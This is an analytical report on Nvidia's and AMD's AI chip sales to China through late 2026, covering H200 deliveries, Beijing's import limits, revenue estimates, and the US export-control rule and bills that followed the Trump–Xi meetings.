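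On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks", and that a few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, and Nvidia did not immediately respond, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *英伟达H200芯片小批量入华 字节腾讯各获万片* (2026).

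Eight days later Nvidia confirmed part of the newspaper's report. Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had shipped H200s to customers based in China during the quarter that ended on 26 July. These shipments made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue. She did not name the customers or say how many chips were shipped, so the figure of 10,000 each still comes from the newspaper's two sources. The shipments to "customers based in China" might also include chips that went to Hong Kong.

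On 28 August, Stan (2026) reported the deliveries in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Three weeks later, in an article about the coming state dinner, she wrote that the licensed chips were still not moving and that Chinese customs was blocking them. That article also mentions the "very few" chips of July, so she presumably did not mean that none had ever arrived. Her claim was a fair description of the trade as a whole. If the Financial Times is right, the two buyers had received 20,000 chips, or 2% to 3% of what Washington had licensed.

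Most likely, no chips had arrived by mid-May, a very small number had by mid-July, and about 20,000 had by mid-August. There was little sign of an increase before the dinner. On 16 September, iNews24 was still reporting the same two buyers and quantities.

### How Beijing limits purchases

The National Development and Reform Commission approves purchases case by case, which gives Beijing close control without a published ban or quota. Officials can approve 10,000 chips for ByteDance and hold the rest of its order. They can also change their minds without announcing it, as they may have done in the spring, when Chinese companies pulled back from purchases they had begun to arrange. This makes it hard for a company to plan a large data centre around chips that may never arrive.

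Beijing also restricts where companies can put the chips. It wants them to keep most of their US quota outside the mainland, and regulators have told them they can ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, according to Deccan Chronicle. Chinese companies can therefore use far more H200s than they can install in their main data centres.

Tom's Hardware reported, however, that Hong Kong cannot power the chips. If ten companies each brought 10,000 chips into the mainland and kept the other 90,000 in Hong Kong, the city would have to host 900,000. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would need about 630 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

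Chinese companies cannot easily send the chips somewhere with more electricity, because BIS still refuses licences by default for their data centres in other countries. Beijing wants most of the chips kept off the mainland, and Washington does not want them in Malaysia or the Gulf. Hong Kong is one of the few places acceptable to both, so a power shortage there could leave much of the allowance unused even if Chinese companies want the chips and can afford them.

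### Why Beijing limits them

The Financial Times report and Lutnick's testimony both give industrial policy as the reason. Beijing wants Chinese data centres to buy Chinese chips so that companies such as Huawei have the revenue and customers they need to improve. Guancha notes that technological self-reliance is central to China's current five-year plan.

The Hong Kong arrangement is good evidence that Beijing wants to reserve the mainland market for domestic suppliers. If it mainly wanted to stop its AI companies from relying on American chips, it would have little reason to let them run the same chips across the border. The arrangement also fits officials' worry in May about tampering, since a compromised chip could do less harm in Hong Kong than in a mainland data centre. But that worry does not explain why they let 20,000 chips into the mainland.

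Those 20,000 chips look like a concession to companies that need computing power now. ByteDance and Tencent both develop large AI models, and domestic chips still can't do some of that work as well as Nvidia's. A small import quota lets Beijing relieve the worst of the shortage while leaving most of the market to Chinese suppliers.

Chinese customers may also no longer want many H200s. Kress said large orders for the weaker H20 never came in the autumn of 2025 because of both politics and growing competition in China, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls. Demand for the H200 appears stronger, since companies were ordering it until they pulled back in the spring. But the longer the restrictions last, the more software Chinese companies will adapt to domestic chips, and the less they will need Nvidia's.

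The first deliveries came about two months after Huang's trip to Beijing and two months before Xi's visit to Washington. Xi's government might have allowed them as a gesture to Trump, or after hearing Huang's case in May, though nobody has reported either. Even if the trip helped, the deliveries were a very small part of what Huang wanted.

### The TrendForce forecast

TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. The share held by Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would fall to 21%, from 34% in 2025, according to Guancha. AI servers are computers built around AI chips, and TrendForce divides the market by whose chips they contain.

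TrendForce's 21% figure for foreign suppliers covers the servers that companies buy in 2026, not the ones they already have, many of which contain older Nvidia chips. A Chinese chip generally does less work than an H200, so if TrendForce is counting servers or chips, foreign suppliers would provide more than 21% of the computing power that China adds this year. If it is counting money, the share also depends on how much each supplier charges. Guancha does not explain which measure TrendForce used.

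A forecast for the Chinese market would presumably also leave out servers that Chinese companies rent or run abroad. A company that buys only Chinese chips for use in China could still train its best model on Nvidia chips in another country.

Even 21% looks high compared with Nvidia's own figures. Huang puts the company's share of the Chinese market at zero, and its H200 shipments in the quarter to July were worth less than $0.9 billion. TrendForce may have expected Beijing to approve more H200s than it has so far. Its forecast may also include products that Huang leaves out, or chips that reached Chinese server makers through other channels. Huang also has a reason to describe Nvidia's position bleakly, because he argues that American restrictions gave the market to Huawei.

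James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, concluded that the chips had arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic suppliers already controlled the market. It is probably too late for Nvidia to regain its former dominance, but it might still be able to sell several hundred thousand H200s if Beijing allowed it. The forecast shows only which companies are expected to make the sales, and those expectations partly reflect Beijing's restrictions.

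### Nvidia's revenue and forecasts

Nvidia had already had similar trouble with the H20, which brought in about 10% of its revenue in the quarter when Washington stopped the sales. After Washington began licensing the chip again, Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had licences but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*.

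Nvidia's forecasts then stopped including any revenue from data centre chips in China, and the company told investors this in each set of results it published in 2026.

| Quarter ending | Revenue forecast, assuming no Chinese data centre chips | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion |
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
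| January 2027 | $130.0 billion | Not yet reported |

The forecasts allow for an error of 2% or 3% either way, and the last covers 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Nvidia published the October figure on 17 November, nearly eight weeks after the dinner, when Kress was interim chief executive in Huang's place. The outlook it gave that day again left out China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia was still not confident enough to promise investors any Chinese sales, despite anything Huang may have heard at Xi's table.

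The zero in these forecasts is a cautious assumption and does not mean that Nvidia expects to sell nothing. Nvidia also assumed no revenue from China for the quarter to July, and then shipped some H200s there. Stan could therefore report in one headline that the chips had reached China and that Nvidia expected no revenue from them. The assumption covers only computing products for data centres, so it excludes other products, such as graphics cards for games.

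Nvidia beat its July forecast by $5.2 billion. The Chinese shipments could have accounted for at most a fifth of that, so China was not the reason for the strong quarter.

### What the chips were worth

Nvidia has not published the price it charged ByteDance or Tencent, but Kress's statement gives an upper limit. Data centre revenue for the quarter was $89.0 billion, so 1% was $890 million. If all 20,000 chips shipped in that quarter, Nvidia received less than $44,500 for each. Some may have shipped in August, in which case their revenue would count towards the next quarter.

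The table assumes a price of $30,000 per chip, a guess within that limit. At $20,000 the results would be a third lower, and at $40,000 a third higher. The table compares the revenue with Nvidia's $96.2 billion for the July quarter and with Huang's 2025 estimate, reported by VectorShift, that China could be worth $50 billion a year.

| Chips sold | Revenue at $30,000 each | Compared with one quarter's revenue | Compared with Huang's $50 billion |
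|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (reported deliveries) | $0.6 billion | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 500,000 (Nvidia's reported stock) | $15 billion | 16% | 30% |
| 750,000 (ten buyers, 75,000 each) | $22.5 billion | 23% | 45% |
| 1 million (ten buyers, 100,000 each) | $30 billion | 31% | 60% |

At the assumed price, the reported deliveries brought in about as much as Nvidia earned in 14 hours. Selling everything the US government had licensed would have brought in as much as a third of what Nvidia earned in a record quarter.

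These sales figures include the US government's 25% share. If the government charged 25% of the full sale price, it would collect about $150 million on $600 million of sales. Kress said the H200 shipments lowered Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing the goods. She did not say why, but the payment to the government could be one reason. At Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75%, goods sold for $30,000 would cost $7,500 to produce. If Nvidia also paid the government $7,500, it would keep $15,000, a margin of 50%.

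### What Nvidia stood to gain in September

Nvidia's most immediate reason to want Beijing's approval was its stock of unsold chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Unlike the H20, the H200 was not designed only for China, so Nvidia can sell it elsewhere, but customers outside China increasingly want newer products. The H200 and the rest of the Hopper generation brought in about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. At that rate, selling $15 billion worth of chips would take almost two years.

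Beyond that stock, more sales to China would have helped Nvidia less than they would have a year earlier. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next financial year, but that the company expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supplies. Memory was especially scarce, and making more H200s for China might have used memory that could go into newer chips with higher margins. Huang had a stronger long-term reason to care about China, because he feared that developers there would build on Huawei's chips and never return to Nvidia's.

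The Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 sales. Trump could have made the sales a little easier by dropping the stop in the United States, but he could not make China's National Development and Reform Commission approve them.

Reaching Huang's $50 billion would probably have required the American government to change its policy as well. Nvidia gave that figure while complaining that it could not ship more competitive products to China, before Trump allowed the H200. By September 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, which had begun shipping in August. US controls still kept Blackwell and Rubin, the chips most other customers were buying, out of China. Xi could have let Nvidia sell the chips it had already made for China, but selling the newer ones would have required Trump's approval.

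## AMD's sales to China by September 2026

AMD sold $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, its first such sales since Washington stopped them in April. The sales made up 3.8% of its revenue that quarter, and AMD expected only about $100 million in the next. Su shared Huang's general interest in looser rules, but AI chips for China were a small part of her business, and AMD was competing for scarce memory and manufacturing capacity to supply customers elsewhere.

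### What the stop cost

AMD (2026) reports an $800 million charge because of the halt, all in the quarter that ended in June 2025. Without the charge, AMD would have made an operating profit of about $670 million that quarter instead of a loss of $134 million.

The $800 million was a write-down of inventory and related costs, though SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as lost sales. It reflects what AMD had spent on the chips, and the lost sales were probably larger because a company normally sells chips for more than they cost.

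At the end of 2025, AMD could sell some of the stock after all, and the resulting partial reversal reduced the net cost for the year to $440 million.

### Licences and revenue

In August 2025 AMD (2025) told investors that it had left the MI308 out of its forecast because the US government was still reviewing its licence applications. Three months later AMD (2025) reported no MI308 revenue from China for the quarter to September. It was selling the chip by late December, so it must have had at least one licence by then. In its results, AMD does not give the date of any licence, the customers or the number of chips.

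| Quarter | AMD's revenue | MI308 revenue from China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $7.7 billion | Almost none after the stop | Unknown |
| July to September 2025 | $9.2 billion | None | 0% |
| October to December 2025 | $10.3 billion | $390 million | 3.8% |
| January to March 2026 | $10.3 billion | $100 million (forecast) | 1.0% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.5 billion | Not mentioned in the forecast | Unknown |
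| July to September 2026 | $13.4 billion | Not mentioned in the forecast | Unknown |

The figures for late 2025 and the $100 million forecast come from AMD (2026). AMD (2026) gave no separate figure for the MI308 in its results for the first quarter of 2026, so the forecast is the best guide to that quarter. AMD did not mention the chip in its May and August forecasts either. Sales may have dwindled or ended, but those forecasts had a margin of plus or minus $300 million, so AMD could have kept selling $100 million worth a quarter without needing to tell investors.

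The MI308 sales also seem to have earned a low margin. AMD calculates that the sales and the $360 million reversal together added $430 million to its gross profit in late 2025. Subtracting the reversal leaves about $70 million of profit on $390 million of sales, an 18% margin, compared with 55% for the rest of the business. If AMD paid the government the 15% that Trump had asked for, about $58 million, that would explain two-fifths of the difference in margins. AMD had already written the chips off, so selling them at a low margin was still much better than not selling them.

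AMD did much better under its licences than Nvidia, which had made only about $60 million from the H20. Chinese companies may have found it safer to buy from AMD because Beijing's security and antitrust complaints had been about Nvidia, but no published evidence shows that this was why AMD did better.

AMD could also hope to sell another AI chip, the MI325X, in China, but the January 2026 rule limited the number based on the chip's American sales. AMD was moving on to the MI350 series by August 2025, so American sales of the MI325X were probably not growing much, and neither was the Chinese limit. AMD did not mention sales of the MI325X to China in the results it announced in February, May and August 2026. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments were "trivial", a statement that also covered chips equivalent to the H200, presumably including the MI325X.

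### AMD's other business in China

AMD's EPYC processors for ordinary servers and Ryzen processors for personal computers have far less of the computing power that the export rules measure, so AMD can generally sell them to civilian customers in China without a licence. Tencent and other cloud companies announced new services running on EPYC processors in early 2026. Lenovo also builds EPYC servers, which it sells worldwide.

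AMD's sales to China are hard to establish from its quarterly accounts. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that 70% of revenue in the quarter to June came from outside the United States, but it assigns sales by billing address. A Taiwanese manufacturer that buys chips for an American data centre would count as a foreign customer, so the 70% figure is a poor measure of sales to China.

A week before the dinner, DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) reported that AMD was changing its approach in China by putting more effort into AI PCs, which can run smaller AI models without a data centre, and "edge" AI, which runs on equipment close to where people use it. AMD was also building communities of Chinese developers and partnerships with universities.

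In 2026 AMD released the Ryzen AI Halo systems, small computers on which developers can write and run AI software using ROCm, AMD's rival to CUDA. If students and programmers in China learn ROCm on machines like these, AMD will keep a following there even while it sells few data centre chips. This resembles Huang's argument about keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, but it does not need a change in the export controls. However, writing software for a desktop machine is very different from training a large model on thousands of chips, and Chinese AI companies will choose their platform mainly for large-scale training.

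### What Su has said about the controls

Su made her clearest public remark about the export controls to investors in August 2025, when she said they had "effectively eliminated MI308 sales to China", according to AMD's transcript. She gave this as one reason AMD's revenue from AI chips had fallen, and did not ask Washington in that remark to change the controls.

Huang, by contrast, has campaigned against the controls in public and with Trump. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (AFP, in The New Indian Express, 2026) describes Huang and Sacks as advising Trump on AI.

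Su was quiet in public but may have argued for looser rules in private. She had less need to than Huang, since AMD could benefit from his lobbying while avoiding the criticism he received from Congress.

### The White House lunch on 29 September

The photograph of Su in the East Room is from Tuesday 29 September 2026, when Trump gave a lunch for the heads of AI companies to discuss AI safety and how far the government should regulate AI. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported that morning that industry leaders were warning about the technology and calling for steps to slow it down. Earlier in the month, Amodei of Anthropic had asked the leading companies to take such steps.

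Trump did not want to slow AI, and told reporters that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Stanciuc (2026) also reported that he backed self-regulation, in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*. The Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) adds a second subject, the expansion of data centres, which more and more American communities were resisting.

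Both subjects mattered more to AMD's sales than the MI308 did. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to install up to six gigawatts of AMD's AI chips, and Anthropic up to two. Microsoft also plans to use them on a large scale. All four companies had a senior executive at the lunch. If the companies slowed their AI development or could not find places to build, they would need fewer of AMD's chips. AMD has also guaranteed data centre leases for some business partners, and could owe up to $4.1 billion if they defaulted.

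The lunch, five days after the state dinner, shows that Su had other business with the administration that week, but it does not explain why she went to the dinner. It also suggests that she was less close to Trump than Huang was. A seating chart that Trump posted placed Huang on his right and Musk on his left.

### Supplies from Taiwan and South Korea

A week after the lunch, Su was in Asia looking for supplies. On 6 October she met TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of many of the world's most advanced chips, and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). She repeated a promise from the spring to invest $10 billion in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026) reported her saying that AMD would increase its investment there because demand for computing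 chips still exceeded supply.

The next day Su discussed memory with SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacked layers beside the processor and lets it fetch data quickly. The Korea Times reported that Samsung has supplied AMD with this memory since 2025. Su had already met Samsung's chairman in March. AMD was also discussing whether Samsung might manufacture some of its chips, which would make AMD less dependent on TSMC.

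Investors were also worried about supply. In August, analysts asked Su whether AMD could get enough high-bandwidth memory. She replied that the company had worked with its suppliers for several years to prepare for 2027, according to GamesBeat. Supply was again one of the main subjects when AMD presented its results in November, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

At the end of June 2026, AMD had committed to paying $30.3 billion, mostly for wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips), other components and rented computing capacity. More than half was due by the end of the year. AMD's MI308 sales in their best quarter equalled a little over 1% of the $30.3 billion.

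### How strong AMD's motive was

AMD had a fairly weak reason to press for more AI chip sales to China in September 2026. It would have welcomed selling any MI308s it still had in stock, which had cost at most roughly $440 million, the amount it had not recovered. Making more would have taken memory and factory time that AMD could use for newer chips with higher margins.

AMD's sales to other customers were also growing much faster than its sales to China could have. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported record data centre revenue of $8.5 billion for the quarter that included the dinner. AMD then forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the last quarter of the year, according to Radar Digital. The increase of $3.6 billion from the previous quarter is about nine times the MI308's revenue in its best quarter.

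The case that AMD had a stronger motive than Nvidia depends on what AMD might sell in China if both governments allowed its newer chips. Huang once estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. If AMD could win a tenth of that, the $5 billion would equal almost 10% of its expected 2026 revenue, but little more than 1% of Nvidia's. Opening the market could therefore matter more to AMD, relative to its size, even though Huang did most of the arguing for it. But Washington was not offering to allow those chips, and AMD would have struggled to make enough of them.

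Su had a better reason to want good relations between Trump and Xi. A trade war could disrupt AMD's sales of ordinary processors in China, and a crisis over Taiwan could cut the company off from the factories that make its chips. Either would probably cost AMD far more than losing the rest of its MI308 sales. This would have been reason enough to accept the dinner invitation, even if she did not plan to ask either president about export licences.

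## US chip restrictions after the dinner

In the ten weeks after the dinner, US policy became less favourable to Nvidia and AMD. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced new limits on selling AI chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three more export control bills to the annual defence bill. Nvidia could still sell the H200 to China under the case-by-case licensing in place since January.

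### The November rule

Chinese companies can train AI models on chips that never enter China, for example by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and sending it their data over the internet. In May BIS had confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could still buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese customers. BIS (2026) said the new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions.

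BIS issued the restrictions as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act before taking public comments. Agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, the day the government published the rule. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

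Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, which takes roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each. ByteDance alone had reportedly received 10,000 H200s by August. Operators can't stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites that work as one system. They also need a licence if they take on Chinese customers after buying the chips for someone else.

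Separately, exporters need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final users are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher there. American companies that run data centres in these countries do not need this licence, but the exporter must report the shipment.

Suppose a Singaporean company orders 5,000 H200s for a data centre in Malaysia and plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and would need one anyway because of the Chinese customer. If the data centre were in Japan, the seller would need a licence only because of the Chinese customer. An American company could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as it kept its Chinese customers below the threshold.

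The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The exemption could matter a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance, but Morrison Foerster calls it the "commercial recommender exception", which suggests that it covers software that chooses which products or videos to show people, not the training of large language models.

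Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS has little direct power over a data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, but it can cut the operator off from new American chips.

Two other parts of the rule are better for Nvidia and AMD. Some chip designers could have advanced processors made at a foreign factory by arguing that the processors were not AI chips for data centres, and BIS made this harder. Nvidia and AMD are presumably unaffected, while Chinese designers may find it harder to use manufacturers such as TSMC. BIS also formally withdrew most of a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, which would have required licences for AI chips across much of the world. Nvidia had strongly opposed that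 rule. The withdrawal brought little immediate benefit because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Why the rule came in November

Huang had resigned four days before the announcement, after scrutiny of his ties to the Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American authorities are investigating whether it diverted some of the chips to China. The company says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

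The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule the latest sign of how the affair was influencing the administration. But the Journal also described the rule as "long-awaited", and officials are unlikely to have written its 132 pages in a few days. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

It may also have affected who controlled the rule. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The Friday before, Bessent had said that four agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, did not. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating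 Megaspeed since 2024. They added that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its records.

Trump did not take a side, telling reporters that one view was friendly to China, the other wanted "a blowup", and both were acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Lutnick and would not mind seeing Huang return to Nvidia. He evidently still felt personal goodwill towards Huang after the scandal, but his administration tightened the controls anyway.

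Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Huang and Nvidia had been "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations had called that argument into question. The argument may have lost support in Washington, but the administration kept the H200 policy, for which Huang had lobbied hardest.

### What the rule means for Nvidia and AMD

The rule applies to AI chips based on their performance, so it covers AMD's products as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia declined to comment, according to AsiaOne, whose report includes no response from AMD.

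Nvidia probably has more to lose. Reuters reported that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed replacing the Biden-era rule. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. That is about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, though the deals were made earlier and over a longer period.

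Nvidia will not necessarily lose that much revenue. It was already short of supplies, so it can sell buyers elsewhere the chips that no longer go to Malaysia. The day after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia still forecast higher revenue for the next quarter. It may have settled that forecast before it knew the rule's details, but it evidently did not expect a sudden drop in sales.

AMD's largest customers for AI chips are American companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. They can equip their own data centres in the five countries without the new licences, so AMD seems less exposed.

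The rule could increase Chinese demand for the H200. If Chinese companies can no longer rent enough computing power in Southeast Asia, they have a stronger reason to ask Beijing to let more chips into the mainland, and Nvidia had plenty of unsold H200s. But Beijing could just as easily tell the companies to buy from Huawei, so Nvidia may not benefit.

### Beijing's response and the Shenzhen meeting

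China objected the day after the announcement. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion that went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way". Both ministries treated the rule as a breach of what Trump and Xi had agreed, as Triolo had expected Beijing to do with any new control.

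BIS announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the home of Huawei. Reuters noted that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings with Beijing, so the timing could have been a negotiating tactic. But *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official as saying before the trip that "we do not negotiate American export controls". This was a broader claim than Greer's in September, which covered only the most advanced chips. It was also an overstatement, since Washington had suspended its affiliates rule in return for Chinese concessions.

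Chip executives were much less visible in Shenzhen than they had been at the White House. Boeing and Google were the American companies featured in AsiaOne's *Chinese, US business leaders to attend APEC summit in Shenzhen* (2026) and in Global Times' *CATL, Baidu, Google and Boeing among global firms* (2026), which describes the business summit's official programme. Stan reported that Musk was also going. Huang had lost his job the week before, though a less prominent representative of Nvidia or AMD might still have attended. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) described Huang as perhaps the strongest proponent in Washington of selling AI hardware to China.

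The two presidents met on the afternoon of 19 November. Bessent and Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the new restrictions, sat beside Trump, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Rubio had also helped stop the sale of Blackwell chips a year earlier. Trump told Xi that "we'll never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge.

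The presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and on keeping the trade truce, which was due to end in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed tariff cuts on about $60 billion of trade, apparently the $30 billion in each direction from September. China's account of the talks included promises of more cooperation on AI and drug control. But Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

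Xi may have raised the rule in private. At least one Chinese official probably did, since two ministries had condemned it two days earlier. Xi said the countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately, such as the chip dispute, to keep them from escalating. The meeting produced no announcement that Washington would withdraw or soften the rule.

Beijing also had reasons not to retaliate at once. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials attributed the new restrictions to divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of preventing more. China could still respond easily by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later in November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the chip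 restrictions as a test of how much the truce could withstand.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act concerns the machines used to make chips. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, can build the ones needed for advanced chips. The US government restricted American exports of these machines to China in 2022, but Chinese chipmakers can still buy some equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers that they cannot get from American ones.

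The bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would close that gap. It would stop companies in allied countries from selling advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers and from servicing machines they have already sold there, according to Guancha. The servicing ban could matter as much as the sales ban because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A factory that loses its supplier's engineers may gradually lose output even if it already has all the equipment it needs.

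American export law covers many foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The United States can therefore restrict exports of much Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, even though Congress cannot change those countries' laws. Washington can also threaten such controls to persuade allied governments to tighten their own.

Nvidia and AMD lose customers when Washington bans the sale of finished chips. A ban on chipmaking machines instead takes sales from toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML, and makes it harder for Chinese chipmakers that compete with Nvidia and AMD to expand. The MATCH Act would make it harder for Huawei to take over the Chinese market, which Huang had warned would happen, so Nvidia has a reason to object to it less than to the other bills.

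Nvidia could benefit more directly than AMD. A shortage of Chinese AI chips would make its unsold H200s more attractive, and Beijing might let more of them in. AMD earns little from AI chips in China. It might face weaker Chinese competition in ordinary processors, but it would also have more to lose if Beijing responded to the act by disrupting trade in general. Both companies would suffer if China cut exports of materials that their suppliers need.

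### The defence bill and the other proposals

The MATCH Act's supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress has passed a version of this law every year for more than half a century, so a measure that might never get its own vote has a good chance of becoming law as part of it. Lawmakers moved the MATCH Act into the defence bill in July, along with two other export control measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

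The table sets out the main measures and their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November rule | AI chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five countries | In force |
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales to China of AI chips as powerful as Blackwell, for at least 18 months | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Diversion of AI chips, which the Commerce Department would have to track | Apparently part of the same agreement |
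| MATCH Act | Allies' sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China | Apparently part of the same agreement |
| Remote access bill by Representative Michael Lawler | Chinese companies' use of American chips over the internet | Passed the House |

The AI Overwatch Act threatens the two companies most directly. It would ban sales of Nvidia's and AMD's most powerful AI chips to China. This would not reduce their current sales, because the administration already keeps chips of that class out of China, but it would take the decision away from the president. When Huang asked Trump to allow Blackwell sales in October 2025, Trump could have approved them on his own authority. If the act became law in December 2026, the president could not approve such sales until the middle of 2028 at the earliest. The ban would not cover the H200, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales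 to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Lawler's bill overlaps with the November rule but would be harder to undo, because a later administration could not repeal a statute by issuing a new regulation. BIS controls the chips according to who will use them, while Lawler wants export law to cover remote access itself.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee is responsible for export controls, and Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Exactly a year earlier, Huang had met privately with the committee's Republicans to argue for selling better chips to China.

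The Huang scandal made the bills more likely to pass. The Business Times reported that critics of China in Congress were using the scandal to push for them, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described anti-Nvidia feeling as growing in both parties. But the scandal was not the reason the bills existed, because lawmakers had put the measures into the defence bill two months before Huang had dinner with Xi and four months before he resigned.

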